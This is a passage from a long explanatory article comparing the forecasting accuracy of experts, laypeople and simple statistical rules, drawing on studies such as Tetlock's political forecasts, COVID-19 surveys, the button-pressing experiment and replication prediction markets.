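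Formulas also depend on someone choosing the right cues, and experts are good at this. In *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, Spence and Brucks gave experts and novices the same complex problem. The experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information than the novices and made more accurate judgments. Most comparisons with formulas skip this step by giving the judge a ready-made list of cues.

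In Karelaia and Hogarth's data on tasks with more than three cues, people's average accuracy was 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when the researchers supplied them. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the supplied cues may not fully explain the gap. The gap is consistent with a common finding in this research that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A hospital could therefore ask its nurses which signs of infection matter and use a formula to weigh them.

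Experts may also notice rare exceptions. Suppose that a formula recommends a loan, but the loan officer has just read that the applicant's employer has gone bankrupt. The formula can't take account of this if it has no place for such news. The full lens model equation includes an extra term for what the weighted sums leave out:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

C is the correlation between the judge's departures from their usual policy and the outcomes' departures from what the cues predict. It is zero if the judge's departures are noise and positive if the judge has good reasons for them.

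In the unpredictable task above, the square root is about 0.65, so the judge would be as accurate as their consistent copy if C were about 0.15, since 0.22 + 0.15 × 0.65 ≈ 0.32. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of only 0.03 for novices but 0.17 for experts, who were using something that the researchers' cues didn't capture. This helps explain why consistent copies were much more accurate than the novices but hardly more accurate than the experts.

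A formula with the best weights could be more accurate than either the expert or the copy. Its accuracy in the unpredictable task would be 0.40, and the expert would need a C of about 0.27 to match it. An expert who overrules such a formula should therefore have a specific reason, such as the employer's bankruptcy, not just a feeling that this case is different.

Much of what experts do isn't prediction. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would work and changed it if they saw a problem. Their colleagues judged them by how much of the building they saved. Surgeons, engineers and therapists also have skills that a forecasting score wouldn't measure. A therapist may be good at helping clients recover but bad at predicting which ones will relapse.

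## Experts and laypeople forecasting public events

Elections, wars and epidemics are hard for experts to forecast because they depend on many people's choices and forecasters have few similar cases to learn from. Experts usually forecast them better than individual laypeople do, but their lead over the average of many laypeople's forecasts is smaller and less reliable. Experts also often struggle to beat a rule that predicts no change.

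### Tetlock's experts

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about 20 years, he collected forecasts from 284 people in politics, universities, business and journalism. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while Dan Gardner and Tetlock's *About this Issue* (Cato Unbound, 2011) puts it at about 28,000. The larger number probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question had three possible answers.

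The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* estimated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as an economy growing by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more than that. According to Collins, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. On average, they were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They were slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all of these, partly because formulas use weak cues more consistently than people do.

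Knowledgeable people can score this badly if they are overconfident. Tetlock called this overconfidence the book's major finding in an interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Suppose an expert choosing among three answers is right half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. If the expert gives their favourite answer 80% and the other two 10% each, their Brier score is 0.06 when they are right and 1.46 when they are wrong, for an average of 0.76. Giving every answer a one-in-three chance always scores 0.67. If the expert gave their favourite answer 50% and the others 25% each, they would beat that with an average of about 0.63.

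Specialists were hardly better at forecasting in their own field than experts from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock concluded that extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively. The experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates, so knowledge helped below that level. But Tetlock didn't test a sample of the general public, so the book can't show that experts are no better than ordinary people.

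### One big idea or many small ones

Some of the experts were clearly better than others, and their style of thinking explained why, while their qualifications, political views and access to secret information did not. Tetlock called people who applied one big theory to everything "hedgehogs", and people who drew on many smaller ideas "foxes". The names come from a line of ancient Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous.

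Hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to call an outcome certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, notes that foxes had an advantage in their own field and outside it, and that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field.

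Foxes also responded better to surprises. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should have changed their mind after an unexpected result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes made about 59% of the change they should have, and hedgehogs only 19%. If someone's confidence in a theory should have fallen from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Foxes were also less likely to misremember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were.

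However, the two groups overlapped, and thinking style seems to predict accuracy less well in later data. In the Good Judgment Project, active open-mindedness, which resembles the foxes' style, was only weakly linked to accuracy.

### Were the questions fair?

Tetlock's questions were unusually hard for experts because he deliberately left out ones they would have found dumb, as the economist Bryan Caplan points out in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*. Experts could easily have answered a question about whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon, for example, while a random guesser would have given it a 50% chance. Caplan argues that Tetlock's book shows experts are overconfident about the things they disagree on, but not that they are wrong about the things they agree on.

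This is a good objection to the comparison with guessing. It is weaker as an explanation of why specialists barely beat experts from other fields, because both groups would have got the easy questions right. But leaving out easy questions could matter a lot in a comparison with the public, since laypeople sometimes disagree with a conclusion that nearly every specialist accepts.

The random guesser also had help from whoever wrote the question about growth, who had to know something about economies to choose three plausible ranges. Without those ranges, someone who knew nothing about the subject might have predicted growth of 20%.

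An expert who thinks that missing a coming war is much worse than raising a false alarm may overstate the risk on purpose. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe this as quite common in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The Brier score penalizes such overstatement, so some experts may have had more accurate private beliefs than their scores suggest. But anyone who relied on their stated probabilities would still have been misled.

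### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock and his colleagues also returned to some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that they could not fully score until 2022. Participants had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores on the halved scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. The last column is calculated from how often the events happened.

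| | Specialists | Generalists | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.15 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire them. They also exaggerated the danger less, although one might expect specialists to overrate the importance of their own subject. Specialists on border disputes had no advantage. This may be because a nuclear programme takes years and needs particular materials and equipment, which gives a specialist more evidence than the sudden collapse of a state does.

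The samples were small. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The result also depends on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

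The generalists in this study were well-informed people, not typical members of the public. Skilled generalists can do well even on technical subjects. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### COVID-19

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

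| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The outcomes other than UK deaths are later estimates, because nobody could count every infection.

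Experts and laypeople both expected far too few deaths, but the experts were closer on all four questions. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2 to 3.2, depending on the question, compared with 3.2 to 8 for numerate laypeople and 3.8 to 25.5 for all laypeople. The experts were still more accurate after adjusting for age and sex.

Experts had a much smaller lead over laypeople on the number of deaths than on infections or death rates. Newspapers were reporting deaths every day, so laypeople had a figure on which to base their forecasts. Many laypeople may also have taken "infected" to mean confirmed cases. Britain was mainly testing people who were seriously ill, so a much larger share of confirmed cases than of all infections ended in death. If laypeople made that mistake, part of the experts' lead on infections and death rates came from knowing what the published figures measured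 rather than from foreseeing the course of the epidemic.

For each answer, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. This is how often the range did contain it.

| | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |
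| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 42% | 10% | 10% |

For a well-calibrated person, about three of the four ranges would contain the outcome. Experts averaged 1.8, numerate laypeople 0.7 and all laypeople 0.5. The experts were badly overconfident, but far less so than laypeople.

Recchia and colleagues also pooled the ranges within each group into a single probability distribution. They scored each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts:

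CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or less, y is the true answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared errors over every possible x, so a forecaster does well by putting most of the probability close to the truth. The experts' pooled forecasts had lower error than the numerate laypeople's pooled forecasts, by 22% for deaths, 10% for infections, 83% for the UK death rate and 72% for the world death rate. Pooling did not make the laypeople as accurate as the experts because most of the laypeople had erred in the same direction.

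The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, and few of them specialised in infectious disease. But specialists were overconfident too. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey from mid-March 2020 in which 18 American disease modellers forecast the number of reported US cases on 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. They did better on deaths during 2020. Their range was 195,000 to 1.2 million, and the eventual count was about 380,000.

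### Social scientists and social change

Social scientists had much less of an advantage in forecasting American attitudes and moods during the same pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments on 12 monthly measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarisation, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists forecast the next 12 months. In November 2020, 120 teams, including some from the first tournament, forecast the next six.

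The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public for the first tournament. These people saw the same 39 months of past data as the scientists, so the comparison mostly tested whether scientists could make better use of it.

The organisers measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average size of the forecast errors / average monthly change in the past data

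Dividing by the usual monthly change allows comparison between a measure that varies a lot and one that varies little. A score above 1 means the forecasts missed by more than the measure's usual monthly change. That is a strict standard for forecasts made up to a year ahead at the start of a pandemic, so the comparisons with other forecasters are more informative.

Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four of the 12 measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers. Their average error was lower on seven of the other eight, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

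The Forecasting Collaborative describes the public's forecasts as an aggregate, but its main statistical test appears to compare the errors of individual laypeople with those of scientific teams. An average of the 802 forecasts might have been harder to beat. The organisers also drew a trend line through each group's forecasts, which is more like comparing the two groups' pooled forecasts. The scientists' line was closer to the truth on five measures, the public's was closer on one, and the lines overlapped on six.

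Simple statistical rules were even harder to beat. One rule predicted the historical average, another added random changes, like those in the past, to the latest figure, and a third extended a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, they beat all three on five, but their errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those of the straight line. Beating all three rules is a demanding test, because nobody knows beforehand which will work best. The scientists beat the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second.

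Teams of scientists were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic or had taken part in a forecasting tournament before. Interdisciplinary teams and teams that used simpler statistical models also did better. About half of the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament they were not significantly more accurate than the public. Teams that modelled the past data were more accurate than the public by about 0.4 standard deviations. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

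Most of these advantages were small. Having published on a topic explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and previous tournament experience explained about 1%. Recent data mattered more. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the period from November 2020 to April 2021 twice. Their average error was 2.54 in May 2020 and 1.99 after they had seen six months of the pandemic. Teams that updated their old forecasts did no better than newcomers who had the same data.

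### Inflation

American consumer prices rose by 7% during 2021, and ordinary households came closer than professional forecasters to predicting the increase. At the start of that year, the median household in the University of Michigan's survey expected prices to rise by about 3% over the next 12 months, while professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected a little over 2%.

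This doesn't show that households foresaw high inflation, since people who always predict it will be right whenever it occurs. Households had also expected around 3% during much of the 2010s, when inflation averaged less than 2% and the professionals were closer. In June 2022, the median household expected inflation of 5.3% over the following year, but the actual figure was 3%. The professionals expected a bigger fall and were more accurate.

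Simply assuming that next year's inflation would equal last year's was less accurate than either group's forecasts at these turning points. This rule would have predicted 1.4% for 2021 and, in June 2022, 9.1% for the following year. Such rules are much more competitive when inflation is steady.

The household figures are medians, so they don't show how inaccurate many individual answers are. Some people expect inflation of 10% or more even when it is low. A professional can therefore be much more accurate than a typical household and still be no more accurate than the median of all households' answers.

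### Elections

As a group, ordinary citizens are good at predicting elections. In 2014, the forecasting researcher Andreas Graefe reviewed 217 surveys, dating back to 1932, that asked Americans who would win the next presidential election. In 89% of them, most respondents named the eventual winner. Over the last 100 days of the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012, these surveys also predicted winners and vote shares more accurately than experts did.

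Citizens know something about how their friends, relatives and colleagues plan to vote, so a survey of their expectations indirectly samples many more people than the number who answer it. Supporters of each candidate tend to be too hopeful, but their errors partly cancel out. Most people have also seen the polls and heard what experts think, so their forecasts aren't independent of expert opinion. Seven elections is also a small sample. In 2016, most citizens and most experts expected Hillary Clinton to win.

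### American democracy

Political scientists have been too pessimistic about American democracy, but they are good at judging which threats are most likely. Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys political scientists and the public, has asked its experts to estimate the chances of events such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts for 69 harmful events, with an average of 254 experts per event. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45%, but only 22% happened. For the October 2024 forecasts, the figures were 44% and 11%.

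The table compares the experts' Brier scores, on the halved scale, with those of some simple rules. The scores for always saying "no" and always saying 22% follow from how many events happened.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Always saying "no" | 0.22 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Always saying 22% | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
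| Median of the experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

Individual experts were barely more accurate than someone who predicted that nothing bad would ever happen. The median expert was only as accurate as someone who answered 22% to every question, although nobody could have known to use that figure in advance.

The median forecasts nevertheless separated likely events from unlikely ones very well. Of the 40 events that the median expert gave less than a 50% chance, only one happened, compared with 13 of the 16 given more than a 75% chance. The experts' forecasts were too high, like those of Brier's rain forecasters, so Little corrected them by estimating how often events had happened at each level of forecast. The correction would probably work less well on new events, because Little derived it from the same events used to test it.

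Experts on American politics were more accurate than other political scientists, and people from outside political science did worst. The experts who rated American democracy lowest were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every event a 50% chance. This fits the idea that general pessimism distorted their forecasts of particular events.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 threats tracked for 2025 and 2026 (30%) had already occurred by August 2026, with more than four months to go. That rate is higher than the earlier one, but the lists of threats differ, so the two aren't strictly comparable. If harmful events have become more common, a correction based on earlier years could make the experts' forecasts too optimistic. Bright Line Watch was still applying such a correction to the forecasts of the 568 experts it surveyed in July 2026.

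In the same survey, these experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 and the public rated it at 52, so the experts weren't simply gloomier than everyone else. No comparable score exists for the public's forecasts of the events, so it's unclear whether ordinary Americans would have been more or less accurate.

### Where experts have a lead

The table sorts the results by what the researchers compared the experts with. A dash means that the evidence above includes no such comparison.

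| | Individual laypeople | Pooled public | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert Political Judgment* | Better than students | – | Slightly worse than predicting more of the same |
| COVID-19 | Better on all four questions | Better on all four, against numerate laypeople | – |
| Social change | Clearly better on 4 of 12 measures | Closer on 5 of 12, further away on 1 | Beat all three rules on 1 of 12, later 5 of 12 |
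| Inflation | – | Worse in 2021, better in 2022 | Better in both years |
| US presidential elections | – | Worse | – |
| Threats to US democracy | – | – | Slightly better than always saying "no" |

Experts' clearest lead is over individual laypeople, and some of it comes from having better information. In the COVID-19 survey, laypeople had to rely on what they already knew and did far worse than the experts. In the tournaments on social change, laypeople saw the same data as the scientists and did nearly as well.

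Whether experts forecast better than the average of many laypeople depends on whether the laypeople's errors offset each other. Hopeful Democrats and hopeful Republicans each overestimate their own party's chances, so averaging their election forecasts improves accuracy. But almost everyone underestimated the number of COVID-19 infections, so averaging their answers did not remove the error.

Forecasting no change is hardest to beat in calm periods, when experts tend to predict too much change. It fails when conditions change sharply, as inflation did in 2021. Experts could improve on it most by predicting such changes, but many did not foresee the scale of the pandemic or the inflation that followed.

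## Experts and laypeople predicting research results

Experts who forecast elections or epidemics often have both more training and better information than the public, so it is hard to tell which makes them more accurate. Forecasts of experiments largely avoid this problem because researchers can show a professor and a student the same short description of a study. They can then ask both to predict the results and score the predictions as soon as the results are in. Nobody can look up the answer, and the forecasts can't change it. The answer is also fairly exact because it is usually an average over hundreds of people, whereas an election happens only once.

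### The button-pressing experiment

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope paid 9,861 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each in 2015 to alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored a point. The workers were in 18 groups of about 550, whose instructions differed in only one paragraph. Some workers could earn a bonus that depended on their score, some could earn money for the Red Cross, and some were just asked to try as hard as they could.

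Forecasters saw the average scores of three groups: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They predicted the average scores of the other 15 groups and could win money for accuracy. The forecasters were 208 academic economists and psychologists, 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers from the same marketplace. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at the 15 results until the academics had finished.

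The table gives the average error in points and the rank correlation between the forecasts and the results. The "pooled" columns show how accurate the average of a whole group's forecasts was.

| | Error, individuals | Error, pooled | Rank correlation, individuals | Rank correlation, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
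| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Individual academics had the smallest errors, though PhD students' errors were almost as small. If errors were normally distributed, a random academic would have a smaller error than a random undergraduate about 57% of the time, and than a random online worker about 74% of the time. Guessing at random between 1,500 and 2,200, which is close to the range of the three scores on the page, would have given an average error of 225 points, and the online workers' average error was larger.

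### Error in level and error in order

The online workers nevertheless put the treatments in order as well as the academics did. A rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the size of the numbers. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's place in one ordering and its place in the other. It is 1 if the orderings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

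The next table shows four of the real results and the forecasts of two invented people.

| Treatment | Actual score | Cara's forecast | Dan's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| A request to try hard | 1,740 | 1,450 | 1,750 |
| News that many people had scored over 2,000 | 1,848 | 1,550 | 1,700 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 1,800 | 2,100 |

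Cara is wrong by about 300 points every time, but her order is perfect, so her rank correlation is 1. Dan's average error is only 97 points, but he swaps the lowest and third-lowest scores. His values of d are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so his rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15) = 0.2. Cara's predictions are more useful to an employer who wants to know which message works best, while Dan's are more useful for budgeting for the bonuses.

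Like Cara, a quarter of the online workers expected average scores at least 200 points too low across the 15 treatments, a mistake that almost no academic made. But the online workers' pooled ordering of the treatments had a correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Their larger number doesn't explain the difference, because in random groups of 20 the average correlation was 0.87 for online workers and 0.76 for academics.

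Three treatments account for about 60% of the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) between the academics' pooled ranking and the actual results. The academics expected a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points to produce the lowest score of all 15 treatments, but it came 11th. They ranked the treatment offering a 1% chance of winning $1 per 100 points fifth, but it came tenth. They ranked a donation of 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross fourth, but it came eighth.

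Behavioural economists have well-known theories that tiny payments can discourage people and that people give too much weight to small chances. The academics' mistakes were in the direction both theories predict, so some academics may have relied on ideas that most online workers had never heard of. But 15 treatments is a small number, and the academics might have done better than the online workers on a different set.

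### Rank, citations and field

Senior academics were no more accurate than junior ones. Full professors' errors were 16 points larger than assistant professors' on average, and associate professors' were 24 points larger. Academics with ten times as many citations had errors about 10 points larger. None of these differences was statistically significant once DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together, so the results don't show that eminence makes people worse at forecasting.

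Specialist knowledge didn't help either. DellaVigna and Pope compared each academic's forecasts on topics they had written about with their forecasts on other topics. Errors were 9 points larger on the topics they had written about, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 8 points, or 5% of the average error. Behavioural economists were not clearly more accurate than other economists or psychologists, and academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research did no better than those who hadn't.

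Eminent professors took no less time on the survey than others, and academics who spent longer on it weren't more accurate, so rushing doesn't seem to explain the result. However, the academics were all quite similar. Most were on the list because they had attended or organised conferences on behavioural research, so even the least specialised knew a lot about the subject. The result therefore shows that status is a poor guide to accuracy within a group of experts, as in Burgman and colleagues' workshops for scientists, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless.

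The academics wrongly predicted that the 15 most cited among them would be more accurate than the rest and that PhD students would be less accurate.

### Finding accurate non-experts

One forecast required no knowledge of psychology. Forecasters knew the scores for bonuses of 1 cent and 10 cents, and one of the 15 treatments they had to predict offered 4 cents. A straight line between the two known scores gives 2,078 points, 54 below the actual score. The academics missed by 88 points on average and the online workers by 265, which suggests that many of the workers hadn't used the known scores.

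People who did well on the 4-cent question also did better on the rest. Among online workers, an error 100 points smaller on that question went with errors about 31 points smaller on the other treatments. The difference was 24 points for students and 10 for academics.

DellaVigna and Pope used this question, together with people's confidence and the time they took, to predict who would be accurate on the other 14 treatments. They derived a formula from nine-tenths of each group and applied it to the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted everyone's accuracy. The table compares the fifth of each group predicted to be most accurate with the whole group.

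| | Error, individuals | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All academics | 175 | 95 |
| Selected academics | 173 | 98 |
| All students | 189 | 92 |
| Selected students | 150 | 69 |
| All online workers | 272 | 144 |
| Selected online workers | 184 | 67 |

The selected students clearly beat the academics. The selected online workers nearly matched the academics individually and beat them when predictions were pooled. Selecting among the academics made almost no difference, because they varied much less in accuracy.

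Among the online workers, most of the gain in accuracy from selection came from the 4-cent question. Without it, the selected workers had an individual error of 223 and a pooled error of 107. The question probably works by removing people who misunderstood the scale, since it was much less closely linked to getting the order right. DellaVigna and Pope also tried paying more for accuracy. They offered one set of workers up to $5 each for good forecasts, instead of a small chance of winning up to $100, but those workers' forecasts were no better.

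### A hundred projects

Later evidence from many subjects is similar to the result of the key-pressing experiment. The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers ask people to predict the results of their studies, such as the effects of regular cash payments to people in Chicago. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts in total. They had results for 66 of the projects.

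Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of a study didn't increase accuracy. This result covers many topics, so it is stronger evidence than the button-pressing experiment that specialisation doesn't help. The Forecasting Collaborative found that having published on a topic helped teams very slightly in forecasting social change, so the two results hardly conflict.

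The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but people generally overestimated the size of effects. Some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies. The platform pays a panel of forecasters to answer most of its surveys, and they were more accurate than other users. Repeat forecasters in general were not more accurate, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the panel's success.

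More confident forecasters on the platform were less accurate. In the button-pressing forecasts, more confident people were more accurate. Students who expected five more of their 15 answers to be close had errors 25 points smaller, and online workers who did so had errors 44 points smaller. In posts about the new results, Vivalt (2025) attributes the link between confidence and inaccuracy to particular overconfident people.

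The direction of people's mistakes may also matter. In the button-pressing experiment, unconfident people's forecasts were too low, and more confident people's were higher. If confident people generally give bigger numbers, this would have made them more accurate in that experiment but less accurate on the platform, where most people's forecasts were too high.

### Behavioural scientists and simple rules

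Researchers can be so optimistic that they are less accurate than someone who predicts that nothing will work. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared simple rules with the predictions that 640 academics and practitioners had made for five earlier studies. The table shows all of these studies except the button-pressing experiment.

| What they predicted | Forecasters | Average prediction | Average result |
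|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 53 programmes on gym visits | 90 | 2.5 extra visits a week | 0.17 |
| Effect of 22 text messages on flu vaccination | 24 | 4.5 extra people per 100 | 2.1 |
| Effect of trials by two US "nudge units" | 237 | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 |
| Whether 44 psychology studies would replicate | 76 | 54% | 32% |

Nudge units are teams that try to influence people's behaviour with small changes, such as rewording a letter. In the first three studies, always predicting no effect gave a much smaller average squared error than the scientists' predictions did (0.03 against 6.02 for gym visits, for example). In the fourth, the psychologists' Brier score was 0.31 on the halved scale, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every study a 50% chance.

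Bowen's rule predicted scores in the button-pressing experiment by drawing straight lines between the three known scores. It treated a delayed or uncertain payment like an ordinary one of the same expected value, and so ignored most of what behavioural economists study. Individual economists were no more accurate than this rule, partly because they overestimated psychological effects. For example, making workers wait two weeks for a 1-cent bonus lowered their average score by 25 points, from 2,029 to 2,004, but the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study expected a fall of 96 points.

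These comparisons put the scientists at a disadvantage because Bowen scored them individually. In the button-pressing experiment, the average squared error was about 50,000 for an individual academic and about 35,000 for the better of two versions of the simple rule. DellaVigna and Pope's figure for the academics' pooled forecast was about 12,600, so the pooled forecast was clearly more accurate than the rule.

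Extreme answers also inflate squared error. The scientists' average prediction for the flu messages was too high by 2.4 people per 100, about as far from the truth as predicting no effect, which would have been too low by 2.1. But the scientists' squared error was 64, compared with 5 for predicting no effect, mainly because some individual predictions were very far off. Extreme answers alone don't explain the poor gym forecasts, because nearly everyone was too optimistic.

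Predicting that every programme will have no effect doesn't help anyone choose between them. A gym manager with 53 ideas needs to know which are likely to work best, and a scientist who overestimates every effect may still rank them well. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) collected 104 papers that included forecasts of research results and found that some ways of pooling the forecasts picked the better of two policies more often than guessing would.

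Experts can also rank results in the wrong order. In one study that Evans and colleagues describe, researchers gave strangers "lost" wallets to see whether they would return them to the owner. Economists expected people to return 69% of the wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Adding money made people more likely to return a wallet, which the economists had not predicted.

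When forecasts are usually too high, multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 can correct them. In the nudge-unit trials, the average result was about a third of the average prediction, so a forecast of 6 percentage points would become about 2. Using the same multiplier for every forecast leaves their order unchanged. The right multiplier would be 0.47 for the flu messages but only 0.07 for the gym programmes, so a correction based on one kind of study could be badly wrong for another. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people whose predictions have been accurate.

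Experience running trials may make forecasters less optimistic. Those who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated effects by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for those who had run none. The difference was not statistically significant, and even the experienced group's average prediction was more than double the average measured effect.

### Political messages

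Political campaigns pay consultants to write persuasive messages, but these practitioners seem no better than the public at predicting which messages will work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested this with 172 messages on 21 issues in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

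The science magazine Cosmos, in *No-one is good at judging spin*, reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than ten years and 91% had helped to develop political messages. Their one advantage was that they didn't overestimate how easy the public was to persuade, as laypeople did. The two groups were about equally good at predicting how well particular messages would do.

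Poor feedback is a likely reason. A consultant soon learns who won an election, but can tell very little from the result about whether one advertisement changed anyone's mind. Practitioners see many campaigns fail to move the polls, so they would learn that persuasion is hard but not which messages are best. Of the practitioners, 72% were Democrats and 11% were Republicans, so the results may not apply equally to consultants on the right.

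*Politicizing mask-wearing*, a smaller study, asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. When everyone overestimates, people can be more accurate just by expecting less, so the professionals may again have been better at judging the overall size of the effects rather than at choosing the best message.

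### Which findings will replicate

A published finding replicates when researchers repeat the study with new participants and get a similar result. Laypeople can predict which findings will replicate somewhat better than chance. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when also told how strong the original evidence was.

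Common sense helps people predict which findings will replicate because surprising findings are more likely to be flukes. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. If half of plausible ideas are true, a positive result for a plausible idea is right 94% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94. If only a tenth of strange ideas are true, a positive result for one is right 64% of the time. A layperson who can tell a strange idea from a plausible one therefore has useful information without understanding the statistics. Hoogeveen and colleagues concluded that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

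Researchers have also predicted replications by betting on them. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the study has a 70% chance of replicating will buy a share at 50 cents, which pushes up the price. The final price combines the traders' forecasts. In one market for 21 social science experiments, described by The Living Library, traders started with $100 each and traded for two weeks. They expected 63% of the studies to replicate, and 62% did. They also gave higher odds to the 13 studies that replicated than to the eight that didn't.

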